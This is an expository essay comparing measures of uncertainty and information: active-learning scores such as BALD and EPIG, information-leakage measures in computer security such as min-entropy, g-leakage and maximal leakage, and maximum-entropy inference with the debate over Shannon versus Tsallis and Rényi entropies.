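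Crupi and colleagues also reanalysed Peter Wason's card puzzle from the 1960s, the best-known puzzle in the psychology of reasoning. Four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and people choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the vowel and the odd number can refute the rule, but in pooled data 89% of people turn the vowel, 62% the even number, 25% the odd number and 16% the consonant. In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater explained this order by assuming that people try to reduce Shannon entropy and that vowels and even numbers are rare. Crupi and colleagues found that the Brier entropy and many other members of the family reproduce the same order, so the results don't favour Shannon's measure over these others. The members of order 0 value only the two cards that can refute the rule,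 as Wason did.

The case for a single measure of human curiosity remains weak. Crupi and colleagues fitted only the majority choice in each task, including only eight plankton tasks, and could adjust two numbers after seeing the choices. They included only the equal-pay groups from the first of Meder and Nelson's two plankton experiments, and no setting of the two numbers could also fit the second experiment. Fitting the choices people make from written percentages requires a much higher value for one of the numbers, the degree, as if these people care more about reaching certainty. Crupi and colleagues accept that people may follow different measures in different situations.

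### What people ought to ask

Students who looked at the eye in the first plankton task chose well, because they had one look before naming the species and every mistake was equally bad. Looking at the claw would have given them twice as many bits but seven fewer correct answers in every hundred. People can also choose badly. Berlin volunteers who uncovered the eye under unequal pay in the first task gave up an average of €0.12 per specimen. Since people's choices can be wrong for the payoffs they face, those choices can't settle which measure a person should use.

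Baron and colleagues thought their participants showed a bias when they took an interest in a test that could not improve the diagnosis. Nelson and colleagues reply that Shannon's measure and impact also assign value to such tests, so whether people are biased depends on which measure the researcher takes as the standard. The test is no use to a doctor who has to name the disease straight afterwards, but it may be quite useful to one who can order another test or has to weigh the side effects of several drugs.

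The game with 40 faces shows why Shannon's measure does well when more questions will follow. A player who always splits the remaining faces as evenly as possible needs 5.4 questions on average, while one who asks about a single face at a time needs about 20.5. The yes-or-no answers form a binary code for the face, so by Shannon's compression theorem the average can't be lower than the entropy, 5.32 bits. If the player could ask only one question and then had to guess, an even split would be no better than asking about a single face. Even in the longer game, halving isn't always best when the available questions are restricted.

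### Programs that choose their own examples

A program that learns to read chest scans needs examples with the right answer attached, and a specialist's time is expensive. In active learning, the program picks the scans for the specialist to label. The usual rule, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), applies Lindley's measure to the program's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. It picks the example whose label has the largest mutual information with the parameters. Since mutual information is symmetric, the program can compute it from its predictions:

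score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the prediction under each setting of the parameters

Suppose every plausible setting gives a scan a 50% chance of showing disease. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate prediction, so the score is 0. The program would learn nothing about its parameters from the specialist's label. Now suppose half of the settings give the scan a 100% chance of showing disease and the other half give it a 0% chance. The average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the score is 1 bit. The label will eliminate half of the settings.

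The BALD score does not depend on what the program will be used for. Suppose one unknown rule applies to adults' scans and another to children's, and each rule has two equally likely versions that give opposite answers. A child's label always follows its rule, and an adult's follows its rule nine times in ten. The child's label then provides 1 bit about the parameters and the adult's provides 0.531 bits, so BALD picks the child's scan even if the clinic treats only adults.

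*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A program is learning a smooth curve from noisy measurements, and its user cares only about the stretch between 0 and 1. If the program measures the curve at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, each measurement provides half a bit about the curve, or 5 bits in total. But the program assumes that points so far apart are practically independent, so it learns essentially nothing about the stretch between 0 and 1. Spreading more measurements over a longer range makes the total information about the curve grow without limit, while the information about that stretch shrinks to zero.

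### Information about predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues measure information about the predictions the program will have to make, instead of about its parameters. Their score, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), is the mutual information between the label of the candidate example and the label of a case drawn at random from those the program will meet in use, averaged over the possible draws.

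In the clinic that treats only adults, a child's scan scores 0. Two adults' labels agree 82% of the time, so an adult's label provides 0.320 bits about another adult's, and the program picks the adult's scan. If one patient in ten is a child, the adult's scan scores 0.9 × 0.320, or 0.288, and the child's scores 0.1 × 1, or 0.100. The child's scan scores higher only when children make up more than about 24% of patients.

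*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), an earlier paper that used the name EPIG, credits David MacKay with introducing the score in 1992 as the mean marginal information gain.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two scores in three sets of experiments. The first used artificial data with two-dimensional inputs, a limit of 50 labels and 100 repetitions. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs to choose from, BALD led to much worse predictions than picking examples at random, because it kept choosing inputs at the extremes. Its results got worse as the pool grew, since a larger pool contains more unusual inputs. EPIG worked well with the large pool.

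The second set used telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, with 300 labels and two kinds of model. EPIG clearly beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others. The third used three versions of a task with images of handwritten digits. In the hardest version, the program only had to tell 1s from 7s, but its pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in all three versions, and its lead over BALD was largest in the hardest. It kept its advantage even when the program had no separate knowledge of the cases it would meet and drew its targets from the pool. EPIG can take more computing than BALD, because a program that sorts inputs into classes has to compare each candidate with many targets.

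Later researchers have changed the target again. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts the approach to estimating how the effect of a treatment differs from person to person. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to foundation models for tables, large networks trained in advance to predict a missing column from labelled rows in their input. The network's parameters are frozen, so information about them is not a useful target. Instead, the method adds a candidate row to the input with each label it might have, and scores the row by how much the prediction for a target row would change. The score is still based on Shannon entropy, and it is zero exactly when no possible label would change that prediction.

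### Uncertainty with a decision attached

All these repairs keep Shannon's formula and change only what the information is about. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and starts from the decision that someone will make with the program's prediction. Like DeGroot, it measures uncertainty by the Bayes risk of that decision and values new data by the expected reduction in that risk. BALD and EPIG are the special cases in which the decision is to announce probabilities, for the parameters (BALD) or for a future label (EPIG), and the loss is log loss. The paper concludes that people who face different decisions need not use the same measure of uncertainty.

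It also corrects a common reading of BALD. Machine learning researchers often divide a program's uncertainty into an epistemic part, which more data would remove, and an aleatoric part, which comes from chance and will remain. They often take the BALD score as the size of the epistemic part. Suppose a program regards every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. It has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss, and the average entropy over all the biases is 0.721 bits. The BALD score is the difference, 0.279 bits. If the coin is actually fair, no amount of data will reduce the uncertainty about a toss. If it lands heads nine times in ten, data will eventually remove 0.531 bits. The score is the program's estimate, before it has seen any tosses, of how much uncertainty data will remove, and the estimate can be far off.

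In the paper's tests with simple models, BALD poorly estimated how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run, especially when data were scarce. Total uncertainty was a better estimate in the settings tested, but BALD still chose better examples than a rule that picks whatever the program is most unsure about. According to the paper, this is because BALD tracks what the program will learn about the parameters from the next label, and a program choosing its next label needs to know about the short run.

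EPIG gives a monist some support, because it fixes BALD's failures by choosing a better target while keeping Shannon's measure. Changing the target doesn't help with the plankton, because the claw and the eye both already carry information about the species, which is exactly what the student wants to know, and the feature that gives more bits still leads to more mistakes.

A pluralist who cares only about correct guesses could replace entropy with the chance of error in EPIG, but that would often give a learning program too little guidance. If the program assigns 70% probability to an answer and the next label can only move that to 60% or 80%, its best guess stays the same, and the label scores zero. Early in training, many labels may score zero this way, even though a hundred of them together would greatly improve the program. Entropy reflects each small change, so it is a useful guide for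 a program that will receive many more labels, even when its users will judge it by its accuracy.

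## Guessing a secret from a leak

Unlike a student or a doctor, who wants evidence that reveals as much as possible, a security engineer wants a system to reveal as little as possible about its secrets, because any output that depends on a password or a cryptographic key helps an observer to guess it. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) describes such a leak in SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. SSH sends each keystroke as soon as the user types it, and the time between two keystrokes depends on which keys they are. In one attack, researchers timed the packets and cut the number of passwords they had to search by a factor of at least 250.

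Engineers can seldom remove every leak, since even a login page that rejects a wrong password rules out one possibility, so they need to know how large a leak is. *Explaining ϵ in local differential privacy* (2022) notes that early work in this field, known as quantitative information flow, used Shannon entropy. That work measured a leak as the mutual information between the secret and the output.

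### Two programs with a 64-bit secret

In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith argued that this measure can mislead. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce much of his paper, "On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow". In his example, the secret is a whole number with 64 binary digits, and all 2⁶⁴ values are equally likely. An all-or-nothing program prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. A nine-bit program prints the secret's last nine binary digits. The observer knows how the program works and sees one output.

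Neither program uses chance, so the secret fixes the output and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the output. The nine-bit program has 2⁹ equally likely outputs and leaks 9 bits. The all-or-nothing program prints 1 with probability 7/8 and prints each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so it leaks

7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 2⁶¹ × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 64 = 0.169 + 8 = 8.169 bits

The all-or-nothing program is slightly safer by Shannon's measure, but it prints the whole secret one time in eight, so a single guess succeeds with probability 1/8. The nine-bit program always leaves 2⁵⁵ candidates, so the probability is 2⁻⁵⁵, or about 3 in 10¹⁷.

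Averaging logarithms hides this danger. After the all-or-nothing program prints a multiple of 8, the observer has 0 bits of uncertainty. After it prints 1, the observer still has 7 × 2⁶¹ candidates, or 63.81 bits. The average is 55.83 bits, against 55 for the nine-bit program. A complete exposure can lower the uncertainty by at most 64 bits, so a one-in-eight chance of exposure lowers the average by only 8 bits, less than the 9 bits the other program always reveals. But a thief gains far more from that chance, because a secret with 55 unknown bits is still practically impossible to guess.

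Smith asked whether the remaining entropy at least limits the chance of a correct guess. Fano's inequality gives an upper limit of 14.3% for the all-or-nothing program and 15.6% for the nine-bit program. The true chance for the all-or-nothing program is 12.5%, so the limit is nearly exact there, and no inequality based on entropy alone could be much stronger. The average number of guesses is no better as a measure, because an observer who keeps guessing until they succeed needs about 392 times as many guesses, on average, with the all-or-nothing program.

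### Taking the logarithm last

Smith proposed starting from the probability of a correct guess. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, and its min-entropy is the logarithm of one over that probability. After an output, the vulnerability is the average, over the possible outputs, of the probability of the best guess. The leak is then

min-entropy leakage = log₂(vulnerability after the output / vulnerability before it)

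Mutual information averages logarithms, while min-entropy leakage averages probabilities and takes the logarithm at the end. For the all-or-nothing program, the vulnerability rises from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻³, so it leaks 61 bits. The nine-bit program leaks 9 bits by either measure.

Smith also considered a 61-bit program, which always prints all but the last three binary digits of the secret. A single guess again has a 1/8 chance of being right, so the min-entropy leakage is also 61 bits. But the 61-bit program is much more useful to a thief who can try eight passwords, because it always narrows the secret to eight candidates, while the all-or-nothing program usually reveals almost nothing.

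### Gain functions

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, defined a measure of leakage that depends on the observer's aim. A gain function g(w, x) gives the observer's reward, between 0 and 1, for choosing action w when the secret is x. The observer picks the action with the highest expected gain, and the g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between that expected gain after seeing the output and before seeing it. If each action is a guess of a single value, with gain 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

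If an observer is allowed eight guesses, an action is a set of eight values, and the gain is 1 if the secret is in the set. Without seeing any output, the observer succeeds with probability 8 × 2⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻⁶¹. The 61-bit program raises this probability to 1, a leak of 61 bits. The all-or-nothing program raises it to 1/8, a leak of 58 bits. If an observer only wants to know whether the secret is odd or even, the actions are "odd" and "even".

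| Program | Mutual information (bits) | Success with one guess | Success with eight guesses | Success in naming odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output | 0 | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁶¹ | 50% |
| All-or-nothing | 8.17 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Nine-bit | 9 | 2⁻⁵⁵ | 2⁻⁵² | 100% |
| 61-bit | 61 | 12.5% | 100% | 50% |

The 61-bit program leaks by far the most Shannon information but is useless to the last observer. If a wrong guess would set off an alarm that the observer must avoid, only the all-or-nothing program helps, because it sometimes reveals the secret with certainty.

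A gain is a loss with its sign reversed, so g-leakage is close to the loss-based information that separated the two medical tests. The main difference is that g-leakage uses a ratio and loss-based information uses subtraction. For a given secret and observer, this choice doesn't change which program leaks more, but it affects how large a leak looks. If a leak raises the chance of a correct guess from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻⁵⁵, the ratio gives 9 bits, while subtraction gives almost zero. Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio because passwords are hard to guess to begin with.

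### When one program is safer against everyone

An engineer may not know what an attacker wants. In *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*, McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014) proved that program A leaks no more than program B, for every gain function and every prior, exactly when A is a noisier version of B. Leaving out part of B's output also counts as noise.

This is Blackwell's theorem. Security researchers first left its harder half as an open conjecture, then reached the theorem independently. In an example from McIver and colleagues, one program prints a person's country of birth and another sometimes adds the state. Anyone can delete the state from the second program's output, so the first program is at least as safe against every attacker, and an engineer can substitute it for the second without knowing who the attacker is.

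The theorem doesn't rank Smith's three programs. Nobody can compute one program's output from another's, so for any two of them, one observer would prefer the first and another would prefer the second.

### A limit that holds for any target

An observer may also want to guess something that is only related to the secret. The ten-coin bag holds nine fair coins and one that lands heads nine times in ten. A toss doesn't help anyone guess whether the drawn coin is fair or biased, so its min-entropy leakage is zero. But suppose each coin has a serial number, and the observer wants to guess the number of the drawn coin. Without the toss, the chance of success is 10%. With it, the observer should guess the biased coin's number after heads and any fair coin's number after tails, which succeeds 9% + 5% = 14% of the time, so the toss multiplies the chance of success by 1.4.

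Maximal leakage, which Issa and colleagues define, is the logarithm of the largest such factor for any target that depends on the secret, including targets that depend on it partly by chance. It has a simple formula:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ (the highest probability that any possible secret gives to an output)

where the sum runs over the outputs. The toss gives 0.9 for heads and 0.5 for tails, a sum of 1.4, so its maximal leakage is 0.485 bits. No target can do better, because an observer who sees a given output can't gain more from it than they would if the secret were the one most likely to produce it. The serial numbers reach the limit because they split the likely answer, "fair", into pieces as improbable as "biased". Issa and colleagues use the same splitting to prove the formula in general.

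Maximal leakage depends on which secrets are possible but not on how probable each one is, which suits an engineer who doesn't know what the attacker already believes. It also stays the same if the observer chooses a target after seeing the output, makes several guesses, accepts a near miss, or has any other gain function. Log loss gave forecasters a similar guarantee for many losses, but Shannon's measure does not provide one here. Issa and colleagues show that maximal leakage is never below mutual information and can exceed it by an arbitrarily large factor. The line that flips 11% of its digits has a capacity of half a bit and a maximal leakage of 0.832 bits. A line that flips 49% has a capacity of 0.00029 bits and a maximal leakage of 0.029 bits, which is a hundred times larger.

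Maximal leakage still averages over the outputs, so it suits an engineer who can tolerate a severe leak if it is rare enough. Local differential privacy is stricter because it caps the ratio between any output's probabilities under two different secrets. The all-or-nothing program fails this test for any finite cap, because it prints 16 only when the secret is 16.

### What Shannon's measure still answers

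Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, says that mutual information suits the limit of many uses of a channel but not an adversary who sees only one or a few outputs. As with the hospital's records, Shannon's measure gives the storage needed for whatever the outputs leave out. For 10,000 independent secrets, that is about 558,000 binary digits with the all-or-nothing program and 550,000 with the nine-bit one. The same figures apply to an attacker who needs all 10,000 secrets and wants to be fairly sure of getting them, since about 2⁵⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰ combinations remain in one case and 2⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the other. Most attackers, though, would be satisfied with the 1,250 or so secrets that the all-or-nothing program prints in full.

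Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow*, defends Shannon's measure in a different way. Smith's comparison assumes that all secrets are equally likely, and Malacaria argues that the analysis of a program shouldn't depend on something outside its code. He proves that, for programs that don't use chance, one never leaks more entropy than another under any prior if and only if it never gives a better chance of guessing the secret under any prior. This result doesn't rank Smith's two programs, because only the all-or-nothing program reveals a secret known to be either 0 or 512, and only the nine-bit program reveals one known to be either 3 or 5. But an engineer whose keys come from a random number generator knows the prior and has to compare the programs under it.

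An engineer can also detect the danger with Shannon's theory by using capacity, the largest mutual information under any prior. For a program that doesn't use randomness, capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which is 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the nine-bit one. Maximal leakage has the same values, so the choice between the two measures matters only when a program adds noise, as with the line that flips digits.

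Malacaria also cites a uniqueness theorem by Nakamura, in which an output sorts secrets into groups that the observer can't tell apart. Among other conditions, the amounts of information in independent outputs must add up, and the amount in any two outputs together must be at most the sum of their separate amounts minus what they share. Shannon entropy is the only measure that meets all the conditions, up to a constant factor. The condition on combined outputs is sensible accounting, but a security engineer has little reason to insist on it. Suppose 100 secrets fill a ten-by-ten grid and one more sits outside it, all equally likely. One program prints the secret's row and another its column, and both reveal whether the secret is the one outside. Each leaks 3.46 bits of min-entropy, they share 1 bit, and together they leak 6.66 bits, which breaks the condition (3.46 + 3.46 − 1 = 5.92). But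 6.66 bits is the right figure, because the two outputs together identify the secret.

Measures built on a particular loss can fail badly too. In an example that Issa and colleagues adapt, a program tosses a coin and prints either a random message or the same message with every binary digit flipped. An observer who wants as many digits right as possible does no better than chance, so a designer who assumed that goal would call the program safe. But an observer can find the whole message in at most two guesses. Mutual information correctly shows that all but one bit has leaked, without any assumption about the observer's goal.

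Mutual information and maximal leakage also belong to a single family, described by Liao, Kosut and colleagues (2019) in *Tunable measures for information leakage*. The family is indexed by a number α that describes the observer. The measure is mutual information when α is 1, for an observer who refines a belief, and maximal leakage when α is infinite, for an observer who makes one best guess. According to *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022), this gave mutual information a meaning for privacy leaks that researchers had been looking for. It is the right measure against an observer scored by log loss.

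### What practitioners use

Researchers in quantitative information flow now mostly choose the measure to fit the threat. In a textbook chapter, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) have the analyst specify the adversary's prior knowledge, a gain function, and whether the relative or absolute increase matters. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) still uses gain functions. In *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024), Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran apply the worst-case approach to the expected number of guesses. All of these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

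Researchers have applied some of this work to real systems. Malacaria reports measurements of leaks in Linux kernel functions, using the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outputs. topete.science's *Quantitative information flow* summarises a talk by Annabelle McIver on an analysis of a government ministry's data releases. The ministry's proposed defences had serious weaknesses, and in some cases a fairly modest attack could re-identify everyone.

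*Comments on Cryptographic Entropy Measurement* (Johnston, 2019) explains that the American standards agency NIST uses min-entropy as its base measure for the random numbers from which systems make keys. Suppose a faulty generator produces the same key half the time and a random 64-bit key otherwise. Its Shannon entropy is 33 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because a thief who tries the common key gets in half the time. Johnston objects that min-entropy doesn't meet Shannon's basic requirements for a measure of entropy. It does break Shannon's staging rule, since for probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 it gives 1 bit directly and 1.29 bits in two stages. But the staging rule requires a plain average over the later choices, and that kind of average made the all-or-nothing program look safe.

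## Filling in a distribution from partial facts

The doctor, the gambler and the security engineer all started out knowing the relevant probabilities, but people often know only a few facts about a distribution and have to fill in the rest. Suppose patients rate a clinic with one, two or three stars, and the clinic publishes only the average, 2.8. That average doesn't determine the chance that the next patient will give one star. If that chance is a, the chances of two and three stars are 0.2 − 2a and 0.8 + a, so a can be anything from 0 to 0.1.

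### Jaynes's rule

In 1957 the American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing, among all the distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the largest Shannon entropy. Any other choice would be more certain, and Jaynes thought the facts could not justify the extra certainty. If physicists know only the average energy of the molecules in a gas, the rule gives the exponential formula they already used for those energies. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list astronomy, geophysics, biology, medical diagnosis and economics among the other fields that use the rule.

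When the known fact is an average, the rule multiplies the probability by the same factor r at each step up the scale, so the probabilities of one, two and three stars are in the proportions 1, r and r². An average of 2.8 requires r² − 4r − 9 = 0, so r is 5.61 and the probabilities are 0.026, 0.147 and 0.826. Their entropy is 0.773 bits.

Someone could instead maximise the Brier loss's entropy, 1 − Σ p². For the clinic it equals 0.32 − 0.8a − 6a², which is largest when a is 0. The probabilities are then 0, 0.2 and 0.8, which rules out a one-star rating although the facts allow one. Maximising Shannon's entropy never rules out a rating the facts allow, because that entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero. The Brier entropy's slope there is finite, so the effect of changing the other two probabilities can outweigh the gain from raising a above 0.

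Counting the possible sequences of ratings gives some support to Shannon's version. Suppose 1,000 patients gave 2,800 stars between them. About 2⁷⁶⁴ sequences contain 26 ones, 148 twos and 826 threes, while about 2⁷¹⁷ contain 200 twos, 800 threes and no ones. If every sequence was equally likely before anyone knew the total, the first split is more than 100 trillion times as likely as the second. But that assumes patients pick their ratings at random, with one star as likely as three, and an average of 2.8 is strong evidence that they don't.

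### Conditions on the method

John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered a more general defence in 1980. Shannon's axioms of 1948 restrict the measure of uncertainty itself, whereas theirs restrict the conclusions that people reach by maximising it. They required the following:

- The facts must lead to a single answer.
- Relabelling the outcomes must not change the answer.
- For separate groups of outcomes, it must not matter whether a person works out the probabilities within each group or handles all the outcomes at once.
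- For independent systems with separate facts about each, it must not matter whether a person treats the systems one by one or together.
- With no facts at all, the answer must be the starting distribution, which in the simplest case gives every outcome the same probability.

They concluded that only Shannon's entropy, or a measure that ranks distributions the same way, meets these conditions. When the starting distribution is uneven, the rule is to pick, from the distributions that fit the facts, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting distribution.

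The condition on independent systems does the most to narrow the choice of measure. If two coins each land heads 70% of the time and nobody has recorded whether they tend to agree, the chance that both land heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Entropy maximised | Both heads | Only the first heads | Only the second heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
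| Brier | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Shannon's rule multiplies the separate probabilities, so it treats the coins as independent. Under the Brier rule, seeing tails on the first coin raises the chance of heads on the second from 70% to 83%, although nobody has any evidence that the coins affect each other.

Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, set out how the logarithm follows. The other conditions imply that the measure is a sum Σ f(p) over the outcomes, for some function f. Suppose the facts are the average of a quantity A in one system and of a quantity B in the other. At the maximum, the slope of f at the joint probability p of two outcomes must satisfy

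f′(p) = constant + λA + μB

where λ and μ are fixed numbers. The slope is therefore one term for the first system plus one for the second. Shore and Johnson also required p to be the product of the two separate probabilities, u and v. So f′(uv) must split into a part that depends on u and a part that depends on v, and only the logarithm turns products into sums in this way. Hence f(p) is p log(1/p), apart from a constant factor and terms that don't affect the answer.

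### Uffink's objection

In 1995 the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink pointed out that the proof assumes more than the axiom states. The axiom is about independent systems, but Shore and Johnson applied it to any two systems with no known connection. Someone who has no evidence of a connection may also have no evidence that the systems are independent.

Uffink proved that, without this extra step, the conditions allow a person to maximise

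U(P) = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

for any positive q, or any measure that increases with U. If there are N equally likely outcomes, U is N whatever the value of q, so it acts as an effective number of outcomes. According to Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, ecologists use the same formula to state how many equally common species a habitat effectively contains. As q approaches 1, the logarithm of U approaches Shannon's entropy. When q is 2, U is 1/Σ p², which ranks distributions in the same order as the Brier entropy.

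All these measures handle systems correctly when a person knows the systems are independent. The person then considers only product distributions, for which the sum Σ p^q is the product of the sums for the separate systems. The best joint distribution is therefore the product of the two distributions they would have chosen separately. For the clinic, the choice of q makes a clear difference.

| q | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
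|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.043 | 0.114 | 0.843 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.026 | 0.147 | 0.826 |
| 3/2 or more | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

Jizba and Korbel derive the same family without assuming Shore and Johnson's multiplication rule, which they call "unwarranted though often reasonable". They then state the missing condition as a separate axiom, strong system independence, which always allows separate systems to be treated as having independent distributions. Adding this axiom leaves only Shannon's entropy. A companion paper, *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), derives the same family by loosening the axioms that define Shannon's entropy directly.

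Uffink's objection to the proof is sound, but it doesn't show whether strong independence is a good rule. A recent review, *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), argues that multiplying the probabilities adds the information that the systems are uncorrelated, so nobody should do it when they know only separate facts about each system. A monist can reply that the rival rules add information too. The Brier figures for the coins include a negative correlation, which the facts support no better than independence. Anyone who has to choose a single joint distribution must assume something about how the systems are related, and independence is a sensible assumption for two coins in different people's pockets, though less so for two share prices.

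### Tsallis and Pressé

The best-known rival to Shannon entropy is the Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σ p^q)/(q − 1), which the physicist Constantino Tsallis introduced in 1988. The Brier entropy is the case where q is 2. The Rényi entropy is the logarithm of U. The Tsallis and Rényi entropies both belong to the Sharma–Mittal family that psychologists fitted to people's questions, with q as the order. For any given q, maximizing either one gives the same distribution from the same facts, because both increase with U.

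Physicists use these entropies largely because they produce power laws. Given a known average, Shannon's rule makes the probabilities of large values fall off exponentially. With q below 1, these probabilities fall off much more slowly, so extreme values are far more common, as in many natural and social systems.

Pressé and colleagues objected that the Tsallis entropy adds connections to the distribution that the data don't support, as the Brier entropy does with the two coins. They thought any connection should come from the data or the starting distribution. They also noted that researchers often choose q by fitting it to a distribution they already have, and asked why anyone would then need a rule to infer that distribution. Shannon's rule can also produce a power law if the known fact is the average of the logarithm of a quantity, as Benoit Mandelbrot showed in the 1950s. *A maximum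 entropy framework for non-exponential distributions* (2015) similarly keeps Shannon's entropy and changes the term that plays the role of energy. Some researchers who use the Tsallis entropy accept part of the criticism, and *Overcoming the Artificial Biases for the Nonadditive q-Entropy* (2018) tries to remove the unwanted connections.

Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms for Wide Classes*, replied that the axioms suit only systems whose parts can be described without their interactions. He based this on how the number of possible configurations grows with a system's size. A hundred coins have 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, and each extra coin adds one bit of entropy. Strong interactions may make most combinations impossible, so the number might grow only as the square of the number of parts. If all the configurations are equally likely, Shannon's entropy is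 then 13.3 bits for 100 parts and 15.3 bits for 200. The Tsallis entropy with q equal to 1/2 goes from 198 to 398, so it roughly doubles with the size of the system, as thermodynamics requires of a physical entropy. Ferro and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider other entropies when the number of configurations doesn't grow exponentially.

Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment*, answered that Shore and Johnson's method can handle interactions of any strength. In the standard model of a magnet, for example, physicists supply the measured tendency of neighbouring atoms to line up, and Shannon's rule gives the rest of the distribution. They also argued that whether entropy grows in proportion to a system's size is a result of the inference, so it cannot be a condition on the rule.

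This last point is persuasive, because a rule for inferring probabilities from facts need not produce a number with the properties of a physical entropy. Rapid growth in the number of configurations is also a weak reason to abandon Shannon's rule. Ten points can be joined into 2⁴⁵ networks and 20 points into 2¹⁹⁰, which is faster than exponential growth, yet researchers routinely infer networks by maximising Shannon entropy. But Tsallis fairly objects that a free choice of constraints can make any entropy yield any distribution, so obtaining a power law by choosing the right constraint proves little. The same is true of obtaining one by choosing q, unless the choice comes from the physics. Tsallis cites cases where it does, such as cold atoms held by laser light, for which theorists derived q from the depth of the light's trap and the recoil of an atom.

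Jizba and Korbel describe a case in which Shannon's rule is the one that adds a connection. Quantum particles can be entangled, meaning they are linked more closely than any ordinary correlation allows. An experimenter measures a joint property of two particles, whose average can be anything from −1 to 1. When the average is between 0.414 and 0.5, Shannon's rule gives an entangled state, although an unentangled state fits the measurement equally well. The rules with q of 2 or more give an unentangled state in that range. The known fact concerns both particles at once, so the example doesn't refute strong independence for separate facts. But it shows that the distribution with the largest Shannon entropy can include a particular feature that the known facts don't require, and an engineer who would lose heavily by relying on entanglement that isn't there should prefer another rule.

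### An axiom for the whole family

Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, propose one more axiom for families of entropies, that the entropy should not depend on the family's adjustable parameter when every outcome is equally likely. For three equally likely outcomes, the Rényi entropy is 1.099, the natural logarithm of 3, for every value of its parameter q. The Tsallis entropy breaks the axiom because it is 1.464 when q is 1/2 and 0.667 when q is 2.

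The axiom selects the Rényi entropies from Uffink's family if Shannon's entropy is to remain a special case, and it leaves only Shannon's entropy in Tsallis's family. It does not fix the value of q for the Rényi entropies, so it does not single out Shannon's among them. Once q is fixed, the axiom also does not change which distribution a person infers, because the Rényi and Tsallis entropies lead to the same one. For the same reason, as Somazzi and Garlaschelli point out, the many datasets that fit Tsallis's distributions are not evidence for his entropy in particular.

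The method estimates q from the data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that give the observed data the highest probability. In simulations with 1,000 observations each, it recovered true q values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 to one decimal place. The true distribution has an infinite mean when q is 1.6, so that simulation replaced the ordinary average with a modified one that stays finite. The method can't find q from yes-or-no data, because every q then fits equally well.

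When q and the other parameter both have their maximum-likelihood values, the average log loss on the data equals the Shannon entropy of the fitted distribution, even though that distribution maximises a different entropy. Somazzi and Garlaschelli attribute this to the independence of the observations. The result is not independent support for monism, because it follows from using maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log loss.

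### Protection against the worst case

Grünwald and Dawid justify maximum entropy without axioms. They imagine a forecaster who knows only the published facts and will be scored by a particular loss. The forecaster wants to minimize the worst-case expected loss over all distributions that fit the facts. Under log loss, the forecaster should announce the one with the largest Shannon entropy, a result they trace to Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

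The clinic shows why. With the probabilities from Shannon's rule, the log loss is 5.249 bits if the next patient gives one star, 2.762 bits for two stars and 0.275 bits for three. Each extra star lowers the loss by the same 2.487 bits, so the expected loss depends only on the average rating, which the forecaster knows. It is 0.773 bits for every true distribution with that average. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the true distribution is the one with the largest entropy, so no other forecast can guarantee 0.773 bits. Similarly, an engineer who knows only the average of many ratings can design a code guaranteed to use about 0.773 binary digits per rating.

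Grünwald and Dawid prove that the same holds for other losses under broad conditions. A forecaster who wants to limit the worst case under a given loss should act on the distribution that maximises the generalised entropy of that loss. Each loss therefore has its own maximum entropy rule. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, adds that each loss has its own counterpart of the exponential formulas that Jaynes's rule produces.

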